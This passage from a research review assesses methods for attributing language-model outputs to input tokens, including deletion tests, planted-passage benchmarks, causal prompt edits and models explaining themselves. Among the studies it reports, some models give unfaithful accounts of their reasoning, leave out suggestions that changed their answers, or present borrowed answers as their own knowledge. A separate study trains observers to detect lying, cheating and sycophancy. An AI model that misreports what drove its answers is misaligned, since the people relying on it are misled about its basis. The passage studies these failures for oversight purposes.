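Zhao and Shan tried to reduce the damage with "soft" versions of the two measures. Instead of deleting a fixed set of tokens, their test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1. It then compares the model's output probabilities before and after:

Soft-NC = D(removed) / D(empty)

Soft-NS = max(0, D(empty) − D(kept)) / D(empty)

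D is the Hellinger distance between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. D(kept) is the distance after the test keeps tokens according to their scores, D(removed) is the distance after it removes them at the same rates, and D(empty) is the distance when every embedding is zero. Higher values are better for both normalised comprehensiveness (NC) and normalised sufficiency (NS).

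Huang and Chan (2026) point out a flaw in these measures in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more text in one test and removes more in the other, so it can do well on both without ranking the words correctly. On long film reviews with a Llama model, integrated gradients kept 18 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.089. Random scores kept 80 words and reached 0.132, the second-best result of the eight methods compared.

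Their remedy gives every method the same budget. Before the test, they raise each score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens and sᵢ is the score of token i. Suppose four words have scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01. The original test keeps 1.34 words on average. For π = 0.5, α is ½ and the scores become 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, so the test keeps two words on average. The words' ranking by score stays the same. Huang and Chan call the new measures π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, calculate them for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, and summarise each curve by the area under it.

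They also introduce an attribution method of their own, Grad-ELLM. In each layer it scores token i by

Hᵢ = max(0, Σ𝒸 w𝒸 λᵢ vᵢ𝒸)

where vᵢ𝒸 is number c in the token's value vector, w𝒸 is the gradient of the target logit with respect to number c in the attention output, and λᵢ is a form of attention weight. For λᵢ, Huang and Chan rescale the match between query and key to run from 0 to 1 instead of applying softmax, so more words receive some credit. The method then combines the scores from several layers. Because it sets negative scores to zero, it can't show that a word lowered the logit. It takes about a third of a second per film review with Llama, compared with 6.5 seconds for integrated gradients.

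Huang and Chan compared Grad-ELLM with seven other methods and random scores, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets of reviews, questions and open-ended writing. The table shows the averages. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a baseline input. Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero at a time, and ReAGent replaces words with alternatives from a second model.

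| Method | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NC | Mistral, π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.487 | 0.520 | 0.454 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.460 |
| Gradient × input | 0.878 | 0.504 | 0.493 | 0.467 |
| Plain gradient | 0.878 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.864 | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.458 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.768 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.461 |
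| Value zeroing | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.516 | 0.463 |
| ReAGent | 0.761 | 0.459 | 0.502 | 0.419 |
| Random | 0.779 | 0.427 | 0.499 | 0.365 |

Grad-ELLM has the highest average π-Soft-NC on both models, but the lead is fragile. On Llama, the lead depends on one dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. Without that dataset, its average is 0.550, behind value zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). On Mistral, the gap between Grad-ELLM and random scores is only 0.021. Huang and Chan also used these same measures to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each model and dataset, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

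No method dominates on π-Soft-NS. DeepLIFT is narrowly ahead on Llama, and two gradient methods tie for first on Mistral. Every method beats random scores on this measure, but Huang and Chan found that the advantage appears only when the test keeps more than about half of the text. They suggest that the model may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or that the methods may put the most important words in the wrong order. The second would be more worrying for coloured text, because readers look mainly at the darkest few words.

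Which method scores best also depends on the test. Huang and Chan also deleted words in order of importance, 5% at a time, and recorded how often Llama's answer flipped. Value zeroing came first on this test. When they started with nothing and inserted the most important words first, DeepLIFT came first and Grad-ELLM beat only ReAGent and random scores. In another version of the π-Soft tests, they held the attention weights at their original values so that the model could not redirect its attention after losing a word. Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama disappeared, and value zeroing had the highest π-Soft-NC.

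Equalising the amount of text removes a source of unfairness, and the low rank of random scores on π-Soft-NS suggests that the new measures detect something useful. However, the model still receives damaged prompts, in which some embeddings are zero, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

### Averaging over plausible words

Another way to handle a missing word is to consider what else could have been in its place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a token by how much knowing it raises the probability of the response:

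A = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with the token unknown) ]

To find the denominator, Shilpika and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary in that position, calculate the probability of the response each time, and average the results, giving more weight to tokens that fit the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only from left to right, so they use Bayes' rule to account for the words after that position.

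Suppose the model warns against the quiche with probability 0.6 if the customer can't eat eggs and 0.2 if the customer can't eat nuts. If both words are equally plausible in the prompt, the average probability is 0.4 and "eggs" scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If a second mention elsewhere in the prompt makes "eggs" 95% certain, the average rises to 0.58 and the score falls to about 0.03. The score therefore measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt and, like leave-one-out, is low for repeated information.

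A negative score means that the response would be more likely, on average, with other tokens in that position. Shilpika and colleagues found one in a prompt that labelled a text "Passage" and asked when NASA launched the Cassini probe. A Llama model with about 1 billion parameters gave a confused reply that contained the right year. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's preferred alternative was part of the word "Sentence". When they changed the label to "Sentence", the model replied, "The answer is 1997", and then commented on the sentence's grammar. This is stronger support for the scores than a plausible heat map, because an edit based on them made the answer clearer.

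They also compared their scores with those of five other methods, including gradient × input, LIME and ReAGent, on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two related measures. In most cases their method was better than the others or close to them. But the comparison used only seven prompts, on six models with between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters. So few prompts can't establish a general ranking, especially since the published results are plots without an overall average or a test of statistical significance.

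The calculation also takes a lot of compute, because it tries tens or hundreds of thousands of vocabulary tokens at every position. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most probable ones in future. This version would resemble a counterfactual tool that changes one token at a time and weights each edit by how natural it is.

### Highlights where there is nothing to find

A method can also have built-in biases, such as a tendency to mark the start of a text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such biases by training classifiers on a task that was impossible to learn. In one version, every text was a random sequence of 20 periods and commas with a random label. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each from different random starting points. The classifiers performed at about chance level, as expected.

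No position in these sequences carries any information, so over many texts each position should receive the highest score about equally often. Kamp and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance to measure how far each method departed from this. The distance is 0 if every position receives the highest score equally often, and it approaches 1 as the method's preference for certain positions becomes extreme. The table shows the results for sequences of periods and commas.

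| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

With ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first position. Integrated gradients was more even across positions but mildly favoured periods over commas. Across three artificial datasets, ModernBERT had equal or lower positional bias than the older BERT on average, but higher lexical bias, which is a preference for particular words or symbols.

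These distances reflect the tendencies of both the method and the model. A network trained on random labels can still respond slightly more to its first token than to the others, and a method that marked that token would then be showing a real but tiny effect. Kamp and colleagues argue that the model can't be the only source, because different methods gave different patterns for the same network. But methods that measure different things could give different patterns without any of them being wrong, so the study doesn't fully separate bias from accurate reporting of tiny effects.

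Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not expose the problem. On sequences of 18 different punctuation marks, every method had average scores between −0.07 and 0.01, because removing any token barely changed the output. The plain gradient looked no worse than the rest, although it had the strongest biases on this dataset with BERT. Scores near zero can still show a user that the marked token made almost no difference. Printing the actual change in the output next to the map would make this clear even on a stretched colour scale.

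Kamp and colleagues then tried a task the classifiers could learn, detecting causal statements. They joined three sentences of the same kind and tested all six orders. If one sentence contains the strongest signal, it appears equally often at the beginning, middle and end, so the highest score should too. Both classifiers had F1 scores above 0.98. With BERT, the highest score fell in the last sentence slightly too often, especially when the text contained no causal statement. The biases were mostly much smaller than in the artificial tests, which suggests that they matter most when the text contains little useful signal.

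The study also found that disagreement between methods can help reveal bias. In all six combinations of artificial dataset and model, the method that differed most from the others in its preferred positions also had the strongest positional bias. The same was true of lexical bias in four of the six. An explanation that differs from the rest is therefore worth checking, although the majority could also be wrong.

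### Answers the model already knows

The model may have learned the answer in training, which weakens deletion tests of attribution scores just as it weakens tests that delete facts from a knowledge graph. This is easy to see in sentence-level tests. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that return only text. The method tries to identify which sentences in a prompt led to a chosen sentence in the answer.

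The method first trains a much smaller network, the surrogate, on prompts and answers from the model under study. The surrogate gives each prompt-answer pair a number called an energy, which is low if the two belong together. Some of its training examples contrast the model's answers with answers written by people or other models, and others contrast matching fragments of prompts and answers with mismatched ones. A second network then learns to pick a few prompt sentences that have low energy with the answer sentence being explained, while leaving out sentences that have high energy. After training, an explanation takes one run of the second network and no queries to the original model.

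Rezaee and colleagues tested whether the surrogate could distinguish the true source of a statement from a distracting sentence on the same topic. A version trained only to recognise the model's own answers succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 95% for one also trained on the mismatched fragments. This shows that the surrogate can recognise which sentence would support a statement, but not that the original model used that sentence.

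To test that, Rezaee and colleagues run the original model again and check whether its new answer still implies the chosen sentence:

gap = S − C

Generative sufficiency (S) measures how well a prompt containing only the selected evidence preserves the sentence, and generative comprehensiveness (C) measures how well a prompt containing everything else preserves it. A low C is good here, but high comprehensiveness is good under the earlier definition, so readers need to check which convention a study follows.

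In one of their two datasets, models write short biographies from a list of facts. Suppose a prompt gives a famous physicist's birthplace, and the method correctly selects that sentence as the source of the birthplace in the answer. With only the selected sentence, the model might state the birthplace 95% of the time. Without it, the model might still do so 90% of the time, because it learned the fact in training. The method would seem to have failed because the gap would be only 5 percentage points. For an unknown person, the same correct selection could produce a gap of 90 points.

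Rezaee and colleagues instruct the models to use only the facts in the prompt. This should help, but a model may not follow the instruction perfectly, and the test doesn't show whether a correct birthplace came from another sentence in the prompt or from memory. Stating a false birthplace would be a better test, for the same reason that contradicting a fact in a knowledge graph is better than deleting it.

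## Tests where the right answer is known or measured

Researchers can avoid relying on memorised answers by putting a false answer in the prompt. Suppose a model answers "Newport" when asked where a Welsh football club has its headquarters, but "Ankara" when the prompt includes a passage placing the headquarters in Ankara. The model almost certainly took "Ankara" from the passage, so a good highlighting method should highlight the passage.

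### Planting answers in passages

Sun and colleagues, whose study the journal *Computational Linguistics* accepted in 2026, built their tests this way. They first asked each model every question without a passage, then kept only passages that contradicted its answer. They tested four scenarios:

- **Conflicting:** one passage places the club in Ankara.
- **Irrelevant:** one passage discusses a wrestling company and places it in Santiago.
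- **Double-conflicting:** one passage places the club in Ankara and another in Calgary.
- **Mixed:** the irrelevant passage comes first and a conflicting one second.

Tests with one passage check whether the answer came from the passage or from the model's memory, and tests with two check which passage the model used.

The questions came from four datasets. World Capital and CounterFact have one-sentence passages with average lengths of 38 and 45, while Fakepedia and ConflictQA have longer passages that average 705 and 593. Sun and colleagues don't state the unit, but it is probably characters, since "The capital of Afghanistan is Valletta." has 39. If so, even the longer passages average about 100 to 120 words.

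The five models were GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Ablation** replaces one token at a time with a padding token and measures the change in the answer's logit.
- **Integrated gradients** uses padding tokens as the baseline and only 10 points along the path. The usual range is 20 to 300, so the test may understate what this method can do.
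- **Attention** shows the weights of one head in the last layer, the one whose output best matches the answer.
- **MechLight**, their own method, can choose a head from any layer.

MechLight scores each head by how strongly it favours the model's answer over the other candidate:

score(h) = (w₁ · rₕ) − (w₂ · rₕ)

Here rₕ is what head h adds to the hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. The vector w₁ converts that state into the logit for the model's answer, and w₂ converts it into the logit for the other candidate. If the model outputs "Ankara", MechLight picks the head that most raises the logit for "Ankara" relative to "Newport" and displays that head's attention weights. The score measures only a head's direct effect, which later layers can cancel.

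### How much the highlights revealed

The main test measures simulatability, or how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. The observer here is a statistical procedure that sees the five highest scores in each passage and tries to tell where the answer came from. The result is the share of uncertainty that the scores remove:

share removed = I(Y; X) / H(Y)

Y is the source of the answer and X is the set of scores. H(Y) is the observer's uncertainty about the source before seeing the scores, and I(Y; X) is how much the scores reduce that uncertainty.

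| Method | One conflicting passage | Two passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | lower than ablation |
| Attention | about 9% | lower than ablation |

Ablation's results varied widely, and its 19.8% is probably a median because it applies to half of the combinations of model and dataset. When the single passage was irrelevant, all four methods did better, and MechLight overtook ablation.

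These results are modest. If half of the answers came from the passage and the observer were equally unsure about each one, removing 19.8% of the uncertainty would raise the observer's accuracy in guessing the source from 50% to about 75%.

The percentages may also be inflated. To estimate the remaining uncertainty, Sun and colleagues look at the five examples with the most similar scores and count how many have each source. In a group this small, four or five examples will often share a source by chance. If the examples were split evenly between sources, random scores would appear to remove 16.8% of the uncertainty on average under the published formula. Integrated gradients and attention fall below that level, so the actual calculation may differ from the description. A second measure, which penalises overfitting, showed similar trends, so the order of the methods is more reliable than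 the percentages.

Another test checked how highly each method ranked the planted answer itself. The score is the average of 1 divided by the answer's rank, so a method that always ranked the answer second would score 0.5. With one conflicting passage, the typical scores were 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients, 0.175 for ablation and 0.147 for attention. With two conflicting passages, MechLight averaged 0.526 and integrated gradients 0.436.

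Integrated gradients was poor at showing whether the model used the passage, but nearly as good as MechLight at finding the answer within it. Sun and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients and attention have no value for showing how a model uses its context, which is too strong for integrated gradients. Finding the answer is an easy task, however, since a plain text search for "Ankara" would succeed every time.

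Sun and colleagues examined 50 failures from each dataset to see why methods missed the answer. In the datasets with short passages, the methods highlighted punctuation or generic words such as "The" in about a third of the failures. In ConflictQA, they highlighted names or descriptions near the answer in about half of the failures, and focused on the question in about half. Some failures showed more than one pattern.

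### Length and position

All the methods became less accurate as passages grew longer. On ConflictQA, they had difficulty ranking the answer among the top ten tokens. If its passages really average about 100 words, this problem occurs in texts much shorter than a typical retrieved document.

With two long passages, ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the second, which was next to the question, while attention and MechLight favoured the first. Swapping the passages didn't remove these biases, so they depend mainly on position.

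These biases may partly reflect how the models behave, since a model could be more sensitive to changes near the end of its prompt even when it copies its answer from the beginning. The biases were strongest in the Pythia models, which suggests that the model plays a part. But the methods also measure different things, and Sun and colleagues could not separate the two causes. For someone checking sources, a result is more credible when ablation and an attention-based method both identify the same passage, because their biases are opposite.

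### Why MechLight's lead is uncertain

MechLight has an advantage over the other methods because it chooses which head to show using the label that the observer has to predict. It shows the head that most favours the passage's answer when the model answered from the passage, and the head that most favours the remembered answer when the model answered from memory.

Both heads are present in the network whichever answer the model gives. If the first always attends to the passage and the second to the question, the observer could learn to identify the source by recognising the head, even if neither head determined the answer. The other three methods explain the model's answer without being given the alternative.

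A fairer test would choose the head by a rule that does not use the label, such as always showing the head that most favours the passage's answer. The observer would then have to rely on how that head behaved. In real use, a tool with both candidate answers could identify the source by checking which one the model gave, so it would hardly need MechLight for that.

Sun and colleagues also ran deletion tests but drew two different lessons from them. They first call it surprising that integrated gradients and attention reveal so little about the source despite their high faithfulness scores. Later they say the better performance of ablation and MechLight supports a link between faithfulness and usefulness. Their published results cover two models, two datasets and two scenarios, which gives eight comparisons for each measure. The table shows how often each method came first.

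| Method | Best comprehensiveness | Best sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Attention | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MechLight | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The comprehensiveness results support the first lesson, and the sufficiency results support the second. A developer would never have picked MechLight by comprehensiveness alone, or attention by sufficiency alone. Some of the wins are also tiny, such as one comparison in which MechLight beat integrated gradients on sufficiency by 2,283.02 to 2,283.39.

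### Measuring causes in ordinary conversations

Planted passages have one obvious cause, but real prompts contain many possible ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a system called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and measures what causes it:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each prompt. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
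2. An investigator, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of the responses.
3. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. In the data used for evaluation, it tries roughly 10 to 15 edits.
4. A judge model checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

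In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including "max", then adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names had misled the model, since the error appeared in only one of 30 responses after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b". Removing the surrounding code made little difference.

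Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, counted it as false if the change was no more than 15 points, and discarded the cases in between. With 30 responses, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance is very unlikely to produce a 50-point change. They also removed edits that changed several things at once or whose effect did not recur in a second experiment.

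The false claims are also plausible, because the investigator had thought each edit worth trying, so the test is harder than spotting an obviously irrelevant word.

### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools help an observer predict these results. The observer, another language model, read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, it could also call one of three tools up to five times. All three read activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text:

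- **Activation oracles** are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- **Natural-language autoencoders** describe in words what the activation at a chosen token represents.
- **Sparse autoencoders** break an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the observer rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect observer scores 1.

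| What the observer could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped Gemini make better predictions than it made from reading the conversation alone, and two made its predictions much worse. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and tokens examined, and had another model revise each tool's instructions overnight, but none of these changes helped. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

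The tools often described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Less direct clues were more common but added almost nothing to what the observer could already work out from the conversation.

Some outputs were misleading. In one conversation, Gemma had to request information about a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user had not named one. Gemma entered "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. The observer concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity from memory and that changing the default would have no effect. When the observer saw only the conversation, it had given the right answer.

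The same kinds of tool have found hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. In those tests, a secret word may appear in the activations but not in the prompt, so it stands out. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is in the prompt, and the observer has to work out which of many visible details mattered.

### What the result leaves open

Karvonen and colleagues did not test token heat maps, so their result does not show whether coloured text would help. They also excluded any tool that edits the prompt or changes the model's activations. The correct label comes from running an edited prompt, so a tool that could do this would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. This rule excludes leave-one-out ablation and counterfactual tools, but attention maps and plain gradients need only the original prompt, so a future test could include them.

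A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigator and judge models, excluding the cost of running the target model. When an edit can isolate a behaviour, running the experiment therefore makes more sense than guessing its result from a display. Displays would be more valuable where no clean edit exists, such as when researchers want to know whether a model secretly recognised that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues regard their negative result as a bad sign for such cases, although their data contain only behaviours that edits can explain.

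### Asking a model to explain itself

A simpler option is to ask the model what it relied on. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B chose two programmes from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. The model wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit, but the show's position in the list mattered far more than its popularity. When the researchers moved it from the top to the bottom, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses.

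A model can also propose its own counterfactual edit, which researchers can then test on the model. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tried this with seven open models and six datasets. For example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered "16" to a maths problem. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model wrote a version whose correct answer was 22, and its own answer to that version was 26.

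In the main test, the researchers asked the models only for an edit. On maths problems, the edits produced the intended answer in at most 13% of cases. On short film reviews, most models succeeded in more than 80% of cases, but they typically changed around half of the text or more. Such an edit shows that the model can write a review with the opposite opinion, but it reveals little about which words determined the model's original answer. In a second test, the models first had to name the parts of the text that had determined their answer and then change only those parts. One Mistral model's success rate on maths problems rose from 0% to more than 70%, but no other model exceeded 10%.

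The results also depended on whether the earlier conversation was still in the prompt. With the simple request, the same Mistral model succeeded on 0% of maths problems in a new conversation and 86% when it could still see the original question and the edit request. The model may have repeated the answer it had been asked to produce. Users who test an edit in the same chat can therefore wrongly conclude that it worked.

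*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measured how close such edits come to the smallest edit that changes the model's prediction. In one task, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. There are only 1,920 combinations of age and education, so the researchers ran the model on all of them and found the closest one that changed each prediction.

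When Mayne and colleagues asked models for a change that would flip the prediction, the edits worked 97% of the time on the income task but were much larger than necessary. On a house-price task, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest house allowed, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When they asked for the smallest possible change, success on the income task fell to 36%, because most edits were too small to flip the prediction. Across all three tasks, the seven models found the exact smallest edit in 2.9% of cases without this instruction and 14.9% with it.

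Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording, so random variation does not explain the failures. More capable models did not do consistently better in this study. However, the models tested included o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have since replaced, and current models may perform differently.

### Training models to name their sources

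In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test on much newer models. Each prompt contained a question and a user's suggested answer, and the model had to end its reply by naming any information it had relied on, or writing "none". The researchers then ran the model four times without the suggestion. They labelled the suggestion influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in these four runs. They labelled it non-influential if the model had not adopted it, or gave the same answer in at least three of the four runs. They left out the remaining cases.

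A model can fail to name a suggestion that mattered or name one that did not. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, so a model that always writes "none" scores 0.50. The table shows results on 1,708 questions for some of the models, including one that Zhou and colleagues trained with their method, CREDIT.

| Model | Named influential suggestions | Named non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
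|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B with CREDIT | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

None of the eleven leading models tested scored above 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, failed to mention the suggestion in 90% of the cases where the suggestion had changed its answer.

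CREDIT trains a model on its own responses after correcting only the final statement. The corrected statement names a piece of information if removing it changed the answer, and otherwise reads "none". On a smaller test of 105 questions, training reduced Qwen3-8B's omissions from 100% to 14% but raised its false attributions from 1% to 14%. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86.

Training the model to report the influence in its reasoning did not have this effect. Balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final statement, the part users see.

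The trained model still made 339 errors in 2,121 responses, or about one in six. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 omissions and 50 false attributions. In 32 of the omissions, the model presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge, so a statement of "none" doesn't prove that the model worked out the answer by itself. In 48 of the false attributions, it credited information that it had not needed.

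The skill also transfers unevenly. CREDIT trains on suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and answers from another AI system. This training improved reports about some other kinds of information, but hardly changed Qwen3-8B's reports about notes in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model. When the researchers trained the model only on users' suggestions, its balanced accuracy for tool results fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

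Like leave-one-out ablation, the definition of influence misses redundant information. A model trained on these labels would learn to write "none" about two matching egg warnings, even though its answer depended on them. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with several pieces of information, but the pieces supported different answers, so this problem did not arise.

### Does a model have inside information about itself?

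A model that reports its own behaviour accurately may have learned patterns that any outside observer could also learn. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size to predict the effects of prompt edits. They trained each model on data about itself and, separately, on the same amount of data about the other. Training improved the predictions considerably, but neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

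*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a different result. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, partly on data made with the CHIVE method, to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate "observer" role. The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 in tests of whether the model had lied, cheated or given in to a user's opinion, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read the conversations and 0.796 for activation oracles. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the tested model's internal states helped the observer.

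The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. A model's activations might indicate that it is lying without showing how it would respond to a different prompt. The comparison in the second study is also less controlled, because the outside models differed from Qwen in size and design, and the researchers did not train Qwen to report on them in return. When the models reasoned before answering, the observer lost its advantage and scored 0.823, about the same as an outside model reading the conversations.

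## Using the tools on real failures and long reasoning

Developers often use a token importance tool after a model has made a mistake, to find out which words led to the wrong answer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried heat maps for this purpose on failures from four standard benchmarks. The GAIA2 failures came from Qwen3-4B, and the rest came from the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

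| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Average input | Failures with a clean token pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 54 tokens | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for agents | 300 | 12,374 tokens | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 116 tokens | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 169 tokens | 19.6% |

### Reducing a failure to two tokens

A wrong answer can run to hundreds of tokens, so Tan and colleagues reduced each failure to a choice between two tokens, one wrong and one correct. They used AttnLRP for contrastive attribution, attributing the wrong token's logit minus the correct token's. Context tokens with positive scores supported the error, and those with negative scores supported the correction.

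The wrong token is the first one where the answer goes wrong. Four language models each proposed a candidate, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The model had to reach a correct result once the researchers swapped in the right token. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the right token's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token more than 2.7 times as probable.

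Most failures did not pass these filters. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds were excluded because the researchers found no replacement token that corrected the answer. On EvalPlus, 43% were excluded because the researchers could not identify the first wrong token. The results therefore apply to the 17% to 41% of failures in which replacing one token corrected the answer. This will rarely be possible when the model misunderstands the whole task or when a small error grows over several sentences.

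### The forbidden comma

In one IFEval prompt, a user asks for a Japan itinerary written in a Shakespearean style and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma. Tan and colleagues compared the comma with the word "and".

If the instruction had worked, "commas" should have a clearly negative score, because the word counts against writing a comma. The word has such a score in Qwen3-4B's heat map but not in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B's, given the same text. Tan and colleagues call the smaller model's pattern underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. The opposite pattern, overweighting an irrelevant token, was also frequent in coding and agent tasks.

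"Underweighting" may be the wrong word here. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues report that AttnLRP gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas" in this case. Both descriptions could be right if "commas" had a positive score, so that mentioning commas made a comma more likely. A developer who thinks the model ignored the instruction might repeat it, while one who thinks the word "commas" is the problem might ask for short sentences that end in full stops. Running both versions would show which works.

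The usefulness of the scores also depends on the method. On this prompt, the plain gradient scored words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean" highest, which would not have helped the developer much.

### How often a map explained the failure

Two people read the heat maps and judged whether each one explained the model's failure. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heat map alone explained most failures, and an attribution graph of the network's layers explained some of the others. On MATH, many failures stayed unexplained even with the graph.

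In one of the MATH failures, Qwen3-0.6B had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then produced 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. The error arose somewhere in the network's arithmetic, not from any word in the prompt, so colouring the prompt can't explain it. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons in such cases.

Their main example of a helpful graph is a prompt that told the model to repeat a request word for word and then answer it. After repeating the request, the model should have written two opening angle brackets, but it wrote "First". The heat map showed strong support for both. In the graph, support for the brackets caught up with support for "First" at layer 16, but later layers added more for "First". More simply, the model apparently kept copying the prompt, in which "First" is the next word after the request. The graph shows where in the network "First"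 came out ahead, but a developer could fix the prompt without it.

The number of cases behind these results is unclear. The percentages in the table imply about 145 clean failures on IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, but an appendix described as covering all of them lists 57. The heat map gave no clue in 23 of those 57.

Whether a map explains a failure is also a matter of judgement. Before discussing their criteria, the two readers agreed on 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases, although they had only three categories to choose from. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of a further set of EvalPlus cases. Hindsight could still have influenced both readers, because they knew which token was wrong and which was right, and someone who knows this can see an explanation in many patterns of shading. Mixing in maps with shuffled scores would have shown how often they accepted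 an explanation that could not be true.

A masking test gives firmer evidence. For 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with the older variant CP-LRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient, which failed in two cases. The highest-scoring tokens clearly included some that the errors depended on. But the test didn't check whether the model then chose the right token. Masking "Japan", for example, might remove the comma but also ruin the itinerary. The published comparison also has no random ranking, so it doesn't show how easily masking any two tokens would remove these errors.

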